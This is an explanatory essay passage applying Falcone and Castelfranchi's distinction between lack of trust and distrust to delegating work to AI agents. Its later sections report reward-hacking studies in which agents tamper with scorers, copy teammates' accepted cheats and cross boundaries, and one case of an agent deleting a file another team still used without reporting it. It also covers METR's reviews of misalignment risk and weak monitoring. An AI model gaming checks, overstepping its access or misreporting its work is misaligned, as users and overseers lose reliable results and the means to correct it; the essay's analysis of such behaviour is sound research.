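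If she counts only the favourable evidence, she has 0.4 and doesn't call. If she gives him full credit, by counting everything unknown in his favour, she has 0.9 and calls. Between these extremes she can count a share *a* of the unknown part:

support = 0.4 + *a* × 0.5

She reaches 0.6 when *a* is at least 0.4. Suppose instead that the evidence against him were 0.5 and only 0.1 were unknown. Even full credit would then bring him to no more than 0.5, and she wouldn't call, because credit can make up for what she doesn't know but can't cancel the evidence against him.

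*PaTAS* (2025), which applies subjective logic to neural networks, uses the same formula but calls the three parts trust, distrust and uncertainty. The label "distrust" would be misleading in Falcone and Castelfranchi's vocabulary, since a value of 0.1 for it doesn't mean that Anna distrusts Marco.

In subjective logic, *a* is the base rate, the probability that a claim is true before any evidence comes in. If 70% of local plumbers do good work, Anna should use 0.7 and arrive at 0.75. Giving credit would then be ordinary statistical reasoning about plumbers. Castelfranchi and Falcone seem to mean more than this, because they say in the 2000 paper that a trustor can evaluate the trustee correctly and still be over-confident, by accepting too much ignorance. How much ignorance to accept is therefore a separate question from whether the estimate is right. Two people could agree on all the evidence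 and on the base rate, yet only one of them might be willing to bet on the unknown part. Either could also reduce the unknown part by asking around, which Castelfranchi and Falcone recommend in the same paper until more evidence would not be worth getting.

Suppose Anna's figures for Marco come entirely from her colleague Sara, who rates him at 0.8 for and 0.2 against, with nothing unknown. Anna gives Sara's word a weight of 0.5. The survey's rule for second-hand opinions multiplies Sara's two figures by 0.5 and treats the rest as unknown, which gives 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The result is the same whether Anna holds back the other 0.5 because she hardly knows Sara or because she thinks Sara is a poor judge. Mere lack of trust in an informant and distrust of one are different attitudes, but here both reduce what Anna learns about Marco by the same amount.

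### Distrust as not giving credit

The book's heading "Distrust as Not Giving Credit" is hard to reconcile with the 2009 definition of distrust. Suppose Anna gives Marco no credit, stays at 0.4 and doesn't call. With only 0.1 against him, she doesn't believe he is unable or unwilling to do the job. On the 2009 definition she doesn't distrust him, but the heading suggests that she does.

One way to reconcile the 2009 definition with the heading is to give distrust the same layers as trust. The definition could then describe the attitude, and the heading could describe the decision, in this case a refusal to bet on what Anna doesn't know. This removes the contradiction, but the difference between distrust and lack of trust would hold only for attitudes, and anyone who turned down a stranger out of caution would count as distrusting him in the second sense.

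Another possibility is that refusing credit sometimes reveals a negative belief that the trustor hasn't made explicit. If Anna gives credit to every other plumber she doesn't know but refuses it to Marco, something about him presumably puts her off. If she refuses it to everyone, her refusal reflects her own caution more than anything about him. Only the first case would be distrust. This agrees better with the 2000 paper, where distrust is about somebody in particular, although the heading contains no such restriction. The difference also matters to Marco, because good references should win over an Anna who is cautious with everyone, but if she has singled him out, he may first have to find out what she holds against him.

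## Deciding whether to rely on an artificial agent

A person can think well of a trustee and still be right not to delegate, because the decision also depends on the possible gains and losses. Suppose Paolo is considering an AI agent that would pay his building's bills every month. It would save him €100 worth of work if it did the job properly, but otherwise he would lose €300 in wrong payments and time spent recovering them.

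If Paolo's degree of trust is 0.7 and he treats it as the chance of success, the expected value of delegating is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300, or −€20. At 0.8 it is +€20, and he breaks even at 0.75. At 0.7 he believes that the agent will probably succeed, so he doesn't distrust it. He has insufficient trust, meaning that his opinion of the agent is favourable but too weak for these stakes.

Castelfranchi and Falcone give much the same rule in their 2000 paper, that one should delegate when the risk accepted in case of failure is smaller than the expected utility of success. They add that the full calculation must include the alternatives. If hiring a bookkeeper would leave Paolo €30 better off, he should hire her even if he trusts the agent at 0.8.

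They also propose capping the possible loss at an "acceptable damage" threshold. If Paolo can't afford to lose more than €250, he shouldn't delegate at 0.8, or even at 0.99, where the expected value is +€96. They think a possible loss can rule out a choice, however unlikely the loss or large the gain, and that good artificial decision makers may need such a threshold too.

Taken literally, the cap would forbid nearly everything, because almost any software could conceivably cause a loss that its user can't afford. Paolo has to ignore sufficiently improbable failures, so probability still matters. But the cap does explain why better evidence sometimes doesn't help, since raising his trust from 0.8 to 0.99 leaves the possible loss at €300. If a spending limit at the bank reduced that loss to €200, which is under the cap, Paolo could delegate without trusting the agent more. Delegating would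 then be worth +€10 even at a trust of 0.7.

### The costs of too much trust and too little

According to Castelfranchi and Falcone, over-confident people delegate to unreliable or incompetent trustees, check their work too little, and leave them choices and plans they can't handle. Overly diffident people want too much proof, check too often, miss good partners, and specify the task so tightly that the trustee can't use its own competence or local information.

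Both lists apply easily to AI agents, although the 2000 paper does not apply them this way. If Paolo tells the agent to "sort out the bills", it might cancel the lift maintenance contract to save money. If he has to approve every payment himself, he loses most of the €100 he hoped to save. If he fixes the amount of each bill in advance, the agent can't pay a higher gas bill in January.

However, checking doesn't have to express distrust. Piotr Cofta, in *Distrust* (2006), argues that a company that audits its accounts is keeping itself open to new evidence, which doesn't mean it distrusts its accountants. He points out that checking can also help the trustee, because someone who checks a party they don't trust may discover that it deserves more trust.

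Castelfranchi and Falcone's rule for how much to check is to stop gathering evidence when its marginal benefit to the decision seems smaller than the cost of getting it, including the time. As an invented example, suppose Paolo's 0.7 reflects ignorance: the agent either handles bills like his well, succeeding 90% of the time, or badly, succeeding 50% of the time, and he considers these equally likely. Delegating is worth +€60 a month in the first case and −€100 in the second, so he would delegate only if he knew the agent handled them well. A trial that settled which was true would therefore be worth half of €60, or €30, for a single month's bills, and €360 if he planned to use the agent for a year.

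If Paolo instead knew from long experience that the agent succeeded 70% of the time, the trial would be worth nothing, because he would learn nothing new from it. It would also be worth nothing if the €250 cap applied and he had no way to limit the loss, since no result could lead him to delegate. So a low degree of trust justifies looking for more evidence only if that evidence could change the decision.

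### What "willingness" means for software

The 2009 definition of distrust covers unwillingness as well as inability, but it is not obvious how a program could be unwilling. In the 2000 paper, however, the belief about disposition concerns willingness only when the trustee has a mind, so Paolo can ask whether the agent will do the job without first deciding whether it has intentions.

Experiments can often separate an agent's ability from its disposition, although this is an inference from the theory of Falcone and his colleagues, not something they propose. In reward hacking, for example, an AI agent cheats to pass an automated check. If the agent does the job properly once someone removes the opportunity to cheat, it was able to do so all along, and the problem was its disposition. If it then fails, it may lack the ability.

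A single incident may not show whether the fault lies in an agent's disposition or in its circumstances. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that programmers reuse. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. If it had information that the file was in use, this looks like a bad disposition. If it had no way of finding out, the circumstances are at least partly at fault, and better records might prevent a repetition.

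For software, the belief in persistence also includes the belief that the agent's disposition will stay the same when its surroundings change. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives strong reasons not to assume this. It reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did so if the cheat they saw had been accepted. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated.

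The effect also carried over to a new problem. With no record of teammates' submissions to copy, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, against 32% of those that had seen an empty record. This makes it harder to apply Castelfranchi and Falcone's division between internal and external causes, because a teammate's cheat is an external event that changes what the agent is disposed to do afterwards. Clearing the record would fix only the circumstances, and the agent would still be more likely to cheat.

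### Responding to lack of trust and distrust

For an AI system, the different attitudes call for different responses. Some of these come from the 2000 paper, and others are inferences:

| Attitude | Sensible response | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of trust through ignorance | Gather evidence while it is worth its cost | Castelfranchi and Falcone's rule |
| Insufficient trust | Limit the possible loss, or choose a better alternative | They compare risks and alternatives; limiting the agent's powers is an inference |
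| Distrust | Repair the system, give it a different task, or refuse to use it | They recommend working on competence or motivation; the other two are inferences |
| Unexamined implicit trust | Find out what one is relying on, then decide whether to test it | Inference |

The best response to distrust depends on its cause. If the agent can't read scanned bills, Paolo can give it only electronic ones. If it cheats, changing the task is riskier, because the same disposition may show up in the new task, as it did in Vaid's experiments.

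Cofta writes that low trust can be repaired but distrust is "the end of a service". That seems too final for software, which a developer can retrain or replace. A repair also makes the old evidence less relevant. If the developer releases a new version that is supposed not to cheat, Paolo doesn't yet have good grounds for believing either that it will cheat or that it won't. The update should take him from distrust to lack of trust, and he needs to test the new version before he can trust it.

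Updates can create a different problem when trust is implicit. Suppose Paolo has used the same accounting program for years, and its maker adds an AI feature that decides which bills are urgent. He may go on relying on the program without noticing that he now relies on the feature too. His good experience with the old program is little evidence about the new feature. He doesn't have to stop using the feature, but he should check how it has sorted a few months of bills.

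### Thin evidence: METR's review

Two recent assessments of AI models illustrate the difference between lacking evidence and having unfavourable evidence. Applying the distinctions to these assessments is this report's inference, not Falcone's.

The first concerns the *Risk Report* (2026) by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The report assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning roughly that a model acts on aims its developers didn't intend, and judged that risk to be low. Anthropic based this judgment partly on the claims that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment it didn't know about was very unlikely. One limitation it listed was that models might recognize tests more often than it believed.

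Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for the evaluation group METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

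The reviewers did not find the evidence strong enough to rule out misalignment, which is different from believing that the models are misaligned. In Falcone and Castelfranchi's terms, their position is closer to lack of trust in the models' alignment than to distrust. Quoting their criticism as a finding of danger would confuse the two.

Their reason for thinking the risk low is also unusual. An agent's inability counts against it when Paolo wants it to do something, but reassures him when he only wants it to do no harm. This reassurance resembles passive trust, except that it doesn't depend on the agent being well disposed. It is also temporary. If models become more capable while the evidence about their alignment stays thin, the judgment of low risk will lose its main support, even if nobody discovers anything bad about them.

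The reviewers did have unfavourable evidence on one point, Anthropic's monitoring. Examples withheld from the public version led them to think it was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a reason to think less of the monitoring but not of the models, so the monitoring should be improved whatever the models turn out to be like.

The response to lack of trust is to get more evidence, and Jurkovic and colleagues had little. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's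 early warning threshold for automated research. This disagreement is more specific than the first review could support, but it concerns a different risk, so it doesn't supply the missing evidence about misalignment.

### Measured cheating: Gray Swan's tracker

The second case provides direct evidence of bad behaviour. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, which gives the average cheating rate of each of 20 models over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent shouldn't.

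The table shows what some of these rates would mean for Paolo, with his original gain of €100 and loss of €300. It is based on the unrealistic assumptions that cheating is the only way to fail and that the agents would cheat on his bills as often as they did in the tests.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating | Expected value for Paolo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | +€97 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | +€68 |
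| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | +€26 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | −€151 |

On these figures, Paolo would have good grounds for distrusting Gemini 3.8 Flash with unsupervised work. The case for distrusting Gemini 4 Hydrogen is less clear. At 18.6%, it is worth using if a failure costs €300, but not if a failure costs €600, because the expected value is then −€30. The rate alone therefore can't show whether distrust is reasonable, because distrust concerns what the trustor needs.

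The average also doesn't show which scenarios the model cheats in. Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% could mean that it cheats in 8% of runs in every scenario, or that it always cheats in two of the 25 and never in the rest. In the second case, Paolo should distrust it only for tasks like those two. He can't easily check how closely the scenarios resemble his bills, because Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data.

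A low cheating rate isn't enough for trust either. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% is good evidence about one part of its disposition, but an agent that never cheats can still misread a bill. Vaid's results also suggest that the rate for an agent working alone could badly understate the problem if Paolo used several agents that could see one another's work.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the claim that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about higher-stakes settings. This is plausible if the cheating comes from a general disposition. Vaid did find that cheating carried over to new problems, but that doesn't show it would carry over to more serious ones. If someone has seen an agent cheat only on minor tasks, diffidence about important ones is easier to justify than distrust. They should watch the agent more closely, or start it on work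 where they can reverse its mistakes.

### Measuring people's distrust of AI

Cheating rates describe agents but don't measure their users' attitudes. Researchers usually measure those attitudes with questionnaires. Chen and colleagues report separate groups of answers, which suggests that a questionnaire about AI should score trust and distrust separately.

However, the wording of the questions could produce the same result. Trust items tend to be favourable ("the system is reliable") and distrust items unfavourable ("the system is deceptive"). Some people agree with almost any statement, and others overlook a negative word. Their answers would make trust and distrust look more independent than they are.

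One way to check is to ask about each quality with both a favourable and an unfavourable word, using "reliable" and "unreliable" as well as "honest" and "deceptive". If the favourable items still group together against the unfavourable ones, wording is a likely explanation. If "reliable" groups with "unreliable" and "honest" with "deceptive", the questionnaire measures two real dimensions, but they are closer to ability and disposition than to trust and distrust.

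Neither version would identify lack of trust unless people could also say they have no opinion. Falcone and Castelfranchi's theory suggests asking separately about the agent's ability, its disposition and the circumstances, and allowing "I don't know" as an answer to each.
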